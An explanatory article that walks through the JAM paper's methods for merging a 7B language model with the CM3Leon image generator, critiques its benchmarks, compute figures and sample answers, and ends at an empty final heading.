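# JAM: Joining a Language Model and an Image Generator into One Multimodal Model (Aiello, Yu, Nie, Aghajanyan and Oguz, 2023)

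## The models JAM was built from, 2022 to September 2023

JAM (Joint Autoregressive Mixture) is a method for joining two neural networks, one that writes text and one that draws images from captions, into a single model that answers questions with text and pictures. *Jointly Training Large Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models* (Aiello, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in September 2023 and was presented in 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Researchers at Meta had already trained both networks, each with 7 billion parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts.

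Emanuele Aiello, the first author, was a doctoral student in Turin. He did the work during a research internship at Meta AI in Menlo Park, according to a footnote in the JAM paper and his speaker page, AI Heroes' *Emanuele Aiello, PhD Researcher, Politecnico di Torino*, which lists the internship. The other four authors, Lili Yu, Yixin Nie, Armen Aghajanyan and Barlas Oguz, were at Meta AI. Neither version of the paper states who did what, but the contribution of Aghajanyan, the fourth author, is easier to see in the work JAM was built from. He was first or joint first author of the papers behind JAM's training objective, batch size and image-generating parent model, and second author of the paper behind its retrieval method.

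### How one model can write and draw

A language model works on sequences of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each entry in the vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one and appends it. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the token that comes next in the training data.

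The tokens in this procedure do not have to be words. But a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, far too many for a transformer, the standard network for language models, to handle as a sequence. A separate network trained beforehand, called an image tokenizer, shortens the sequence. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The tokenizer's encoder produces one vector for each 8 × 8 patch of the image and replaces that vector with the nearest of 8,192 entries in a learned codebook. The image becomes a grid of 32 × 32 codes, or 1,024 tokens, which is 192 times shorter than the original sequence. A decoder turns the codes back into pixels, but some detail is permanently lost. The tokenizer that JAM uses had extra training on faces and prominent objects, where viewers notice errors most.

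Text tokens and image codes can then go in one sequence, with a special "break" token marking each change from one to the other. When JAM answers a question, it writes text until it produces a break token, generates the codes of an image, then goes back to text. It continues until it produces a token that ends the answer. The sequence can hold 4,096 tokens, so four images would fill it.

The usual measure of how well such a model predicts is perplexity. For a sequence of $t$ predicted tokens, Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives it as

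$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, given the ones before it. Lower is better. A model that hesitates evenly between $k$ tokens at every step has a perplexity of $k$. On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, Aiello and colleagues measured 149.0 for the parent that draws, which is about as uncertain as an even choice among 149 tokens. That would be a terrible score for English text, but the two are not comparable. A few words make up much of any text, whereas a tokenizer uses its image codes about equally often, so there is less to guess from. Perplexity also depends on how the tokenizer cuts up the data, and comparisons are only safe between models that share one.

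### CM3: moving the gap to the end

An ordinary autoregressive model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. If every training example is a caption followed by its image, the model learns to generate images from captions but not to caption images. Aghajanyan, Huang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *CM3* by rearranging the training sequences.

*Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the trick with the caption "Image of a chameleon", followed by the codes of the picture. In this order, the example trains the model to generate an image from text. In the rearranged version, a mask marker replaces the words "a chameleon" in the caption. The image codes still follow the caption, but a second marker and the missing words now come after them. The model still predicts from left to right, with the same loss, $-\log p(x)$, but it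 now has the whole picture to its left when it predicts "a chameleon", so predicting those words is captioning. The same method can fill in a missing part in the middle of an image, using the parts on both sides.

In the original version, the number of masked spans comes from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, limited to between 1 and 16, and the endpoints are random. Most documents therefore lose a few long spans rather than many short ones. Older masked language models such as BERT also had context on both sides, but they learned from only about 15% of the tokens in each sequence, while CM3 learns from nearly all of them. The rearrangement also seems to do little harm. When Aghajanyan and colleagues later trained text and speech models with and without it, the curves they fitted to the losses were almost identical.

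Aghajanyan and colleagues trained CM3 on web news and English Wikipedia, with the page markup and 25 million images left in place. They avoided the wider web because others had documented pornographic and racist material in datasets drawn from it. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and represented each image with only 256 tokens. It could draw a recognizable scene but not a sheep's face, and it sometimes left out the car when asked for a landscape with a red car.

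Its image-quality score was 29.56, close to the roughly 28 of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator of 2021. This score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. An image-recognition network converts each real and each generated picture into a list of 2,048 features. FID then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

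$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets have the same statistics. FID compares whole sets, so it is a poor measure of whether any one picture fits its caption.

### Retrieval: giving the model examples to look at

*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Modeling* (Yasunaga, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses retrieval augmentation, in which a search program finds related image-caption pairs in a database and puts them in front of the input before the model starts. Without retrieval, a model has to store the Eiffel Tower's appearance in its weights to be able to draw it.

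The search uses CLIP, a pair of networks that map texts and images to vectors in a shared space. The program represents each database entry by the average of its text and image vectors, and ranks entries by the inner product of that average with the request's vector. The closest matches are often near-copies of one another, so the program skips any candidate whose similarity to the request or to an entry already chosen is above 0.9. During training, it also drops 20% of the words in the request to add variety.

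Yasunaga and colleagues trained two CM3 models of 2.7 billion parameters, one with retrieval and one without, on the same 150 million captioned images and with the same amount of compute. The retrieval database consisted of those same images, so the model with retrieval had easier access to the information but no extra information. Retrieval lowered FID from 29.5 to 15.7.

### When text and images get in each other's way

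A network that does two jobs may do both worse than two specialized networks would. In January 2023, Aghajanyan, Lili Yu and their colleagues tried to work out when that happens. They ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, speech and captioned images, with models from 8 million to 30 billion parameters.

For a single kind of data $j$, they used an existing formula for the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $T$ tokens:

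$$L_j(N, T) = E_j + A_j N^{-\alpha_j} + B_j T^{-\beta_j}$$

$E_j$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. For a model trained on $T$ tokens of each of two kinds, $i$ and $j$, they proposed

$$L_{ij}(N, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[L_i(N, T) + L_j(N, T)\right] - C_{ij} + A_{ij} N^{-\alpha_{ij}} + B_{ij} (2T)^{-\beta_{ij}}$$

The first term is the average loss of two separate models. $C_{ij}$ is the largest reduction in loss that can come from what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the loss added by sharing one network, and they shrink as the model and the data grow. If $C_{ij}$ is larger than their sum, the two kinds of data help each other, which the authors call synergy, and if it is smaller, they compete. They tend to compete in small models and should help each other in a large enough one.

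The model size needed for synergy depends on which two types of data are combined. For speech and text, the formula predicted that crossing into synergy with the least compute would take about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The authors then trained a model of 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did cross. They also fitted the formula to captioned images combined with text but didn't run a similar test, so the prediction of synergy for JAM's pair of skills is an extrapolation. Increasing model size also helps less with captioned images than with code. By the fitted exponents, doubling a model's size cuts the model-size penalty by about 8% for captioned images and about 23% for code.

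These results give a reason to prefer starting from two models already trained for one task each over training a 7-billion-parameter model on text and images from scratch. Aiello and colleagues do not make that argument, but they took their batch size, 8 million tokens per training step, from the study.

### CM3Leon, the parent that draws

CM3Leon combined these pieces at larger scale. Aghajanyan is one of its four joint first authors and its corresponding author. He is also listed first among the writers of Meta AI's announcement, *Introducing CM3leon* (14 July 2023). The name is pronounced "Chameleon", which causes some confusion because Meta gave the name Chameleon to a different model in 2024.

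The version that JAM uses has 7 billion parameters in 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. Yu and colleagues trained it with the CM3 objective and retrieval augmentation. They used licensed pictures from the stock-photo company Shutterstock to avoid disputes over ownership. JAM keeps their change to the objective, which prevents a masked span from crossing a break token. Without this rule, the model might learn to begin an image halfway through.

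With two retrieved examples, CM3Leon reached an FID of 4.88 on MS-COCO, a record at the time, with a reported fifth of the training compute that comparable methods needed. The score was 5.78 with one retrieved example. Without retrieval it was 10.82, worse than the 7.23 of Parti, a Google model with 20 billion parameters that also used no retrieval. The record therefore depended on retrieval, and partly on selection, because Yu and colleagues generated eight images for each caption and used CLIP to choose the best.

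The training run covered 2.4 trillion tokens, but almost none of them were text. The dataset held 340 million images, which make about 350 billion tokens at 1,024 codes each, while the captions came to only about 3 billion. Each training example also included three retrieved image-caption pairs, which brings one pass over the data to about 1.4 trillion tokens, and the 7B model trained for longer than one pass.

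The shortage of text showed when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned CM3Leon to answer questions about pictures. On OKVQA, a test whose questions need outside knowledge, it scored 23.8, against 44.7 for Flamingo, a 9-billion-parameter model from DeepMind that had seen 100 billion tokens of text. CM3Leon beat Flamingo by 37.6 to 28.8 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photographs, so it had some ability with language. But 3 billion tokens of captions will not teach a model to explain how to do something. In an undated interview with the Armenian site Itel.am, Aghajanyan said of his team's response to ChatGPT, "We skipped the text only, but focused on multiple modalities at once". JAM made up for the missing text by joining CM3Leon with a language model.

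### The parent that writes, and the case for joining

*Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov, May 2023) had already introduced GILL, a way to add images to a language model with little compute. GILL connects OPT-6.7B, an open language model from Meta, to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that removes noise rather than predicting tokens. Both models stay frozen, meaning that their weights don't change during training.

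To produce a picture, GILL's language model emits eight special image tokens. A small four-layer transformer converts the model's internal states for those tokens into 77 vectors, in the format that Stable Diffusion normally receives from its own text encoder. The training objective is to match these vectors to the ones the encoder produces for the same caption, so the image generator doesn't have to run during training. Training changes only 50 million of about 8 billion parameters and takes two days on two graphics processors.

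That economy limits what can pass between the two halves. Everything the image generator receives about the conversation has to fit into what is, in effect, a translated caption, and neither of the big networks can adapt to the other. Aiello and colleagues wanted a deeper connection, which required two models that worked the same way internally.

Meta had a suitable language model, with the same dimensions as CM3Leon. It was the smallest of four that Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) trained for *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, which investigates why the loss sometimes shoots up in the middle of training very large models. Aghajanyan was not an author on that paper. The model has 7 billion parameters, and its loss did not shoot up in this way.

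| | CM3Leon | Text parent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Layers | 32 | 32 |
| Width | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Training tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Of which text | about 3 billion in the dataset | all |
| Longest sequence | 4,096 tokens | 2,048 tokens, later 4,096 |

The only mismatch was in sequence length, which Aiello and colleagues removed by training the text model on another 30 billion tokens at the longer length. The two models also shared a text tokenizer. Every weight matrix in the layers of one had a counterpart of the same size in the other, and both models predicted the next token. Because the models matched in these ways, JAM could try three methods of combining them: averaging their weights, placing the weights side by side in a wider network, and running both networks together, with each using the outputs of the other's layers.

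Joining the two models could also offer a way to combine their skills with far less training than starting again. The original models had been trained on a total of 3.8 trillion tokens, and the joined model was trained on about 50 billion more. That is about 1.3% of the original total, slightly more than the "less than 1%" stated in the paper's introduction.

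## Three ways of joining two trained models, and how each performed

Aiello and colleagues combined the two models' weights in three ways, then trained each joined model on the same mixture of text and captioned images. Most earlier work on merging networks tested the merged model without further training.

All three methods work on the weight matrices in a transformer's layers. Each parent model has 32 layers. Each layer takes in a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token and has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the tokens so far. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, then compares the current token's query with all the keys and adds up the values in proportion to how well their keys match. A fourth matrix turns this sum into the output. The feed-forward part then passes each token's vector through two larger matrices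 with a row of hidden units between them.

### JAM-Uniform: averaging the weights

JAM-Uniform has the same shape as each parent. Every weight starts as the mean of the two corresponding weights in the text parent (llm) and CM3Leon (img):

$$\theta_{average} = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{llm} + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_{img}$$

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function, as an example with two hidden units shows. Each unit multiplies the input $x$ by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second weight. The network's output is the sum of the two units. In network A, the first unit has the weights 1 and 1, and the second has −1 and −1, so the output is $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also outputs $x$. Averaging the two networks pairs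 every 1 with a −1, so all the weights become 0 and the averaged network outputs 0 for any input.

Large networks have the same problem on a huge scale. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings of the units in a three-layer network with 512 units per layer. Chance determines which one a training run produces. They wrote programs that reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging, and joined two separately trained image-recognition networks with no rise in loss anywhere on the straight line between their weights.

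Transformers are harder to line up because the weights of two models can differ by much more than a reordering even when the models behave identically. Attention depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and adjust the key matrix to cancel the effect. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that reordering alone often fails for this reason. Using the wider set of transformations, they found the first low-loss straight paths between separately trained GPT-2 models, two years after JAM.

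In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured how much the loss rises on the straight line between two models from Pythia, an open family of language models. For unaligned models with a billion parameters, the loss rose as much as 4.60 above the average of the two ends, which multiplies perplexity by about 100. Aligning the models by comparing their weights didn't help (4.75), but transformations trained to lower the loss along the line cut the rise to 0.23, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.3. The rise doesn't depend only on size, since it stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another open model.

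Aiello and colleagues averaged the two models' weights without aligning them first, and the models had learned from different kinds of data, which probably made the mismatch between them worse. They give no scores for the averaged model before further training, so we can't tell how much of either original model remained, though the results for Pythia suggest very little did.

### JAM-Width: a network twice as wide

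JAM-Width has 32 layers like its parents, but each token's vector has 8,192 numbers. It starts as the text parent's vector for the token followed by CM3Leon's. Each weight matrix therefore needs twice as many rows and twice as many columns, and Aiello and colleagues fill it with two copies of each parent's matrix. For the queries, with $W_t$ as the text parent's matrix and $W_c$ as CM3Leon's, this gives

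$$W_{joint} = \begin{pmatrix} W_t & W_t \\ W_c & W_c \end{pmatrix}$$

They do not discuss what this matrix does to the two halves of the vector, $h_t$ and $h_c$, but multiplying it out shows a problem:

$$W_{joint}\begin{pmatrix} h_t \\ h_c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} W_t\,(h_t + h_c) \\ W_c\,(h_t + h_c) \end{pmatrix}$$

The text parent's matrix worked well on $h_t$, but in JAM-Width it is initially applied to the sum of $h_t$ and a vector from a different network, whose 4,096 positions have different meanings. CM3Leon's matrix has the same problem. If the vector is placed on the left of the matrix instead, the signals still mix, and the two halves of the result are identical.

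Zeros in the top right and bottom left corners would avoid this. The resulting block-diagonal matrix gives $W_t h_t$ and $W_c h_c$, the same outputs each parent computed on its own. The halves would still affect each other in a few places, such as the normalization steps, which rescale the whole vector at once. Otherwise, the model would start as two working networks side by side, and training could then replace the zeros wherever a connection was useful. The paper has no test of this arrangement.

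The paper does test another version, in which the average of the two parents' matrices fills the right-hand column. As printed, this version multiplies CM3Leon's half of the vector only by the average, never by CM3Leon's matrix.

### JAM-Cross: two whole models that read each other

JAM-Cross keeps both parents intact and runs every token through both of them. Between their layers, Aiello and colleagues insert blocks of cross-attention, which is attention with the queries from one network and the keys and values from the other. For information flowing from CM3Leon to the text parent at layer $l$,

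$$Q = W_{q,l}H_{llm,l-1}, \quad K = W_{k,l}H_{img,l-1}, \quad V = W_{v,l}H_{img,l-1}$$

$$H_{cross,l} = \text{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$H_{llm,l-1}$ and $H_{img,l-1}$ are the vectors from the previous layer of each parent, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns the match scores into proportions that add up to 1. A second block does the same in the opposite direction. DeepMind's Flamingo had used cross-attention in only one direction, to bring image features into a language model.

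The two networks also share one table of token vectors at the input. The rows for text come from the text parent, and the rows for image codes come from CM3Leon. CM3Leon's layers therefore initially receive captions as vectors they weren't trained on, and the text parent's layers receive image codes, which were not in their training at all. At the output, a new linear layer reduces the final vectors of both networks from a combined 8,192 numbers to 4,096, which the model uses to predict the next token.

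### Checking the sizes

The paper gives little detail about the inserted blocks, but their size can be worked out. In a standard transformer layer of width $d$, attention has four $d \times d$ weight matrices and the feed-forward part has two $d \times 4d$ matrices, for a total of $12d^2$ weights. One parent has 32 layers of width 4,096, so its layers hold $12 \times 32 \times 4{,}096^2$, or 6.4 billion, weights. The table of vectors for 56,320 text tokens and 8,192 image codes adds about 0.3 billion, bringing the total close to the stated 7 billion.

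For JAM-Cross, the total depends on what a block contains. The table below excludes the token vectors and counts two blocks at each insertion point, one for each direction.

| Model | If blocks are full layers | If blocks are attention only | Stated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents, no blocks | 12.9B | 12.9B | 13B |
| Blocks every fourth layer | 16.1B | 14.0B | 16B |
| Blocks every second layer | 19.3B | 15.0B | 19B |
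| Blocks at every layer | 25.8B | 17.2B | 26B |

The stated sizes match full layers almost exactly, so the blocks must include feed-forward parts as well as cross-attention, although the equations show only cross-attention. JAM-Cross therefore has about 6.4 billion new weights, as many as one parent model. Doubling the width quadruples the weights, so the same formula gives 25.8 billion for JAM-Width, close to the stated 26 billion.

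### Continued pretraining

Aiello and colleagues trained each model for 5,960 steps of 8 million tokens. If 8 million means $2^{23}$, or 2,048 full sequences, the total is 50.0 billion tokens. The data came from two pools of 30 billion tokens each: captioned Shutterstock images from CM3Leon's training set, and text from web crawls, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The researchers set the peak learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to a quarter of the rate used in CM3Leon's original training.

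The methods section of the ICLR version gives the correct share of the parents' training data, 1.3%. The introduction's "less than 1%" is too low, both overall and for the text parent alone. The image pool held only 30 billion tokens, so at least 20 billion of the 50 billion must have been text, unless the run repeated some images. Those 20 billion tokens equal 1.4% of what the text parent had seen.

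The paper also states that training took about a day on 256 A100 graphics processors for all models. That is realistic for JAM-Uniform but not for JAM-Width. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so JAM-Width, with 26 billion weights and 50 billion training tokens, needed about $7.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. At their theoretical maximum speed, 256 of these processors can perform about $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ in a day, and real training runs fall well short of that speed. JAM-Cross would have needed more than 80% of the maximum to finish in a day, so it probably also took longer.

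### How much each model kept

The first six tests below are multiple-choice, and the models answered them without seeing any examples. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, ARC covers school science, StoryCloze involves choosing the right ending to a short story, and Winograd and Winogrande involve working out what an ambiguous word refers to. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with the approximate score for guessing in brackets. The last row is perplexity, where lower is better.

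| | Text parent (7B) | CM3Leon (7B) | JAM-Uniform (7B) | JAM-Width (26B) | JAM-Cross (19B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (50) | 76.7 | – | 62.4 | 57.8 | 75.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (25) | 45.9 | – | 28.5 | 31.4 | 41.6 |
| ARC-Easy (25) | 67.7 | – | 42.6 | 31.6 | 67.2 |
| StoryCloze (50) | 79.3 | – | 63.5 | 54.7 | 79.8 |
| Winograd (50) | 83.9 | – | 47.8 | 50.2 | 81.0 |
| Winogrande (50) | 66.2 | – | 49.7 | 51.9 | 66.0 |
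| MS-COCO perplexity | – | 149.0 | 177.5 | 159.5 | 147.6 |

The JAM-Uniform results don't support the conclusion Aiello and colleagues draw from them, that the parents' knowledge "can be recovered mainly from the parameter average". Over six text tests, JAM-Uniform kept an average of about 24% of the text parent's lead over guessing. On PIQA its lead was 12.4 points and the parent's was 26.7, so it kept 46%. It also kept 46% on StoryCloze, 41% on ARC-Easy and 17% on ARC-Challenge, but did no better than guessing on Winograd and Winogrande. On images, it did worse than a version of CM3Leon with only 760 million parameters, which has a perplexity of 168.8.

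Even the 24% may not come from the parents, because a new model with random weights would also learn something from 50 billion tokens. The paper has no such model for comparison, so we can't tell whether averaging gave JAM-Uniform any head start.

JAM-Width is nearly four times as large and does even worse on text, keeping about 17% of the parent's lead. It does better on images but is still clearly behind CM3Leon.

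JAM-Cross keeps about 94%. Its score drops by more than three points only on ARC-Challenge. Its image perplexity is slightly lower than CM3Leon's, which Aiello and colleagues attribute to the new language skills and the larger number of parameters. A simpler possible explanation is that JAM-Cross got further training on the same kind of images, since Yu and colleagues reported that CM3Leon's loss was still falling when they stopped training it. After a shorter run of 25 billion tokens, JAM-Cross had an image perplexity of 149.0, the same as CM3Leon's. To find the cause of the improvement, which is less than 1%, one would have to train CM3Leon alone for equally long.

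A program that sent text to one parent model and captions for drawing to the other would do about as well in this table as JAM-Cross, with no extra training. JAM-Cross could add pictures that fit several paragraphs of text, or text that takes account of earlier pictures, but the table doesn't measure either ability. Aiello and colleagues report no FID score for any JAM model. They rely on perplexity, which they believe correlates with image and caption quality.

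### Which parts of the design mattered

Aiello and colleagues also varied the number of cross-attention blocks and the starting weights of JAM-Width. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia and on MS-COCO:

| Version | Size | Wikipedia | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAM-Cross, no added blocks | 13B | 7.86 | 153.2 |
| JAM-Cross, every fourth layer | 16B | 8.55 | 151.7 |
| JAM-Cross, every second layer | 19B | 7.18 | 149.0 |
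| JAM-Cross, every layer | 26B | 7.53 | 152.4 |
| JAM-Width, copied weights | 26B | 7.34 | 159.5 |
| JAM-Width, half averaged | 26B | 9.0 | 175.4 |

The JAM-Cross versions were trained on 25 billion tokens. The JAM-Width version with copied weights was probably trained on the full 50 billion, because its MS-COCO score is the same as in the main results, so comparisons between the two methods are not quite fair.

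Without any added blocks, the two parent models run separately, and only the final linear layer combines their outputs. This version predicts images better than JAM-Width, although it has half the parameters and probably had half the training. It is close to what a block-diagonal JAM-Width would compute, so the result fits the idea that mixing the signals at the start did harm. The Wikipedia scores don't fit that idea, because JAM-Width does better there, with 7.34 against 7.86 for the separate parents (lower is better).

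Cross-attention blocks at every second layer gave the best scores on both measures, and Aiello and colleagues used that version for everything that followed. Blocks at every fourth layer, however, made the text score worse than no blocks, by about as much as blocks at every second layer improved it. It's hard to see why fewer blocks would hurt if cross-attention helps, and if new, untrained blocks disturb the parent models, more of them should do so more. The paper gives one number per version and no repeated runs, so a single bad run could explain the whole pattern. If so, the choice of every second layer over every layer is also less certain.

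For JAM-Width, copying beat averaging on both measures. The averaged version's image score of 175.4 is close to JAM-Uniform's 177.5, which makes sense if CM3Leon's half of the vector passed only through averaged matrices at the start.

JAM-Width's text results are the strangest. Its Wikipedia perplexity of 7.34 is as good as that of the JAM-Cross versions, but it barely beats guessing on the multiple-choice tests, scoring 31.6% on ARC-Easy against 67.2% for JAM-Cross. Wikipedia was part of the training data, and many words in an encyclopedia article are easy to predict from the few words before them, so a model could predict them well without being able to answer a science question. That may not be enough to explain such a large gap, which Aiello and colleagues do not discuss. They also give no Wikipedia score for the text parent, which would show whether 7.34 is good.

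## Training JAM to answer with text and pictures

After continued pretraining, JAM-Cross could write text and draw pictures from captions, but its training data had not included illustrated explanations. Aiello and colleagues taught it to produce these in a second stage, instruction tuning, with only about 4,000 examples.

### The tuning data

A thousand of the examples contain only text and come from LIMA, a 2023 collection of carefully chosen prompts and responses. The other 3,000 are articles from wikiHow, a website of illustrated how-to guides. Aiello and colleagues sampled evenly from the site's categories and kept only articles with a community rating above 90 out of 100. They used each article's title as the question and changed the phrase "This article" to "The following answer" so that the text would read like a reply.

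wikiHow guides often have a picture for every step, but JAM has no room for that many. Three images take 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 of its 4,096 tokens, which leaves 1,024 for the question and all the text, or roughly 750 words. Aiello and colleagues therefore kept at most three images per article. Retrieval augmentation makes the limit tighter, because a retrieved image also takes 1,024 tokens. With one retrieved image in front of the question, three new ones would leave no room for text at all.

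Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes over the data, and took less than two hours on 64 A100 graphics processors. Aiello and colleagues then picked the model from the ninth epoch by hand, because they found that perplexity didn't track the quality of the answers.

The learning rate schedule is puzzling because training on the 4,000 examples alone would have ended before the rate reached its peak. The rate rose over the first 300 steps, with a batch size of 1 million, presumably tokens. At that batch size, 4,000 examples of at most 4,096 tokens make about 16 steps per epoch, or fewer than 250 in the whole run. A second version of the tuning data also included some captioned Shutterstock images, which would make the run longer, but the paper doesn't state how many of these images it used.

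### Style or knowledge?

LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and instruction tuning only teaches it which style and format to use when answering people. As evidence, LIMA showed that a model tuned on 1,000 good examples could compete with models tuned on much larger sets. Aiello and colleagues argue that the hypothesis also holds for images, because JAM quickly learned the style of illustrated answers from a small dataset.

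That result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, since they tried only one dataset size. To test it, one could tune the same model on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 articles and ask people to rate the answers without telling them which version produced each one. If the hypothesis is right, the ratings should stop improving early. The test would also have to separate style from ability, for example by asking for pictures of things that are common in the tuning articles but rare in the pretraining images. If more articles made those pictures much better, the model would be learning more than style from tuning.

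### Generating an answer

JAM switches between text and pictures at each break token and generates each new part with all the earlier text and image codes as context.

At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, or logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Aiello and colleagues used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a chosen total, here between 0.8 and 1. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a total of 0.8 keeps the first two, and the model picks between them at random in proportion to their probabilities.

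Pictures drawn this way may follow the text only loosely, so JAM also uses classifier-free guidance. For each image code, it computes the logits twice, once with the text and once with a mask marker in place of the text. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{logits}_{cf} = \text{logits}_{uncond} + \alpha_c\,(\text{logits}_{cond} - \text{logits}_{uncond})$$

Here "cond" means with the text and "uncond" without it. If $\alpha_c$ is 0, the text has no effect, and if it is 1, the result is the ordinary prediction. Aiello and colleagues used values of 3.5 and 4.

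Suppose the text mentions a red car, and for one patch of the picture the model has to choose between a red code and a grey one. These invented logits show what guidance does when $\alpha_c$ is 4:

| | Red | Grey | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the text | 1.0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| With the text | 1.5 | 1.8 | 43% |
| With guidance | 1.0 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2.0 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 86% |

The text alone made red more likely, but still less likely than grey. Guidance turned that small shift into a clear preference for red. Guidance requires a model that can also predict images without their text. JAM needed no extra training for this, because the CM3 objective had already taught it to work with masked text. But guidance doubles the number of predictions for each picture, from 1,024 to 2,048.

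You, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-correction Optimization for Interleaved Multimodal Generation* that a single guidance strength is a crude way to control a series of pictures. Each new picture has to show the next step while keeping the same person, object or room as the last one, and these two aims can conflict. In *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used separate strengths for the text and the earlier pictures. Exaggerating the influence of the earlier pictures lowered scores on both tasks they checked.

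### What tuning did to the images

Tuning made JAM worse at predicting ordinary captioned photographs. Its perplexity on MS-COCO was 147.6 before tuning and 190.2 after tuning on LIMA and wikiHow alone, which is worse than the 168.8 of a CM3Leon model with one twenty-fifth as many parameters. When Aiello and colleagues mixed in the Shutterstock images, perplexity rose only to 164.5. Adding the images prevented slightly more than half of the increase in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

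These numbers don't show whether JAM lost ability or only changed its style. wikiHow's pictures are mostly drawings, so a model tuned on them should give photographs a lower probability, even if it can still produce good ones. Measuring FID before and after tuning would help separate the two explanations.

A much larger experiment had a similar drawback. In *IntReal*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tuned an open model called SenseNova-U1 on about 99,400 illustrated documents. Its score for the richness of its text rose from 21.8 to 28.2 out of 100, but its score for the look of its pictures fell from 79.6 to 75.1, and its score for how well the pictures fitted the context fell from 87.3 to 83.0. Further training on images alone, with rewards for good ones, recovered more than half of both losses.

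JAM's text ability after instruction tuning is unknown. Before tuning, JAM-Cross kept about 94% of its parent text model's lead over random guessing, but Aiello and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on the tuned model that produced their published answers.

### The published answers

The abstract calls JAM's performance at generating text with images "unparalleled". The evidence for this is about 30 printed answers, with no human ratings, image-quality scores or benchmark results. Captions in the September 2023 version label the main examples "selected", but neither version gives the number of answers they were selected from.

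JAM does best with general advice. Its answer on how to improve physical fitness is sensible and doesn't depend on knowing a particular fact. It recommends measuring current fitness, planning both diet and exercise, leaving days for rest, and seeing a doctor first about any medical condition.

The answer about a trip to Yosemite National Park does depend on facts, and many of them are wrong. It sends the visitor to Venice Beach, which is in Los Angeles, and then to "Yahoo Dome", which does not exist. It also mentions real places, such as Glacier Point and Mariposa Grove, so a reader who doesn't know the park can't easily tell which parts to trust. JAM had retrieval augmentation for this answer, but that supplies captioned pictures rather than travel guides.

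The Yosemite answer is one of several with mistakes. JAM's list of sights in Turin includes Piazza San Marco, which is in Venice, and a church supposedly designed by Brunelleschi and finished in 1558, more than a century after his death. Its recipe for avocado toast recommends the trash can as "an ideal place to put the melted butter". Many of the answers also stop mid-sentence.

Aiello and colleagues compared JAM with GILL on four requests: ideas for a birthday cake, a bridal hairstyle, a landscape painting and a pizza with bacon. They took GILL's outputs from the GILL paper. For the cake request, GILL's text was "I'm not sure what you mean by customised", while JAM listed twelve ideas, including a tomato-themed cake. JAM's texts are more complete, but GILL's language model had no instruction tuning, so much of the difference probably comes from the tuning rather than from how JAM joins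 its parent models.

A fairer comparison would be to tune JAM's text parent on the same 4,000 examples, with a caption in place of each picture, and have CM3Leon generate pictures from the captions. If people rated those answers as highly as JAM's, the deeper connection between the two networks would not have noticeably improved the answers.

Aiello et al. report that JAM usually produces one image and at most two, and that it works best when a question resembles a wikiHow title and the subject is a concrete object. They trained it only for single questions, not for conversations. They show three failures, on time travel, playing the guitar and writing a research paper, in which the pictures didn't fit the text. They also expect JAM to inherit its parent models' tendency to invent facts and produce biased images.

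### Was JAM the first?

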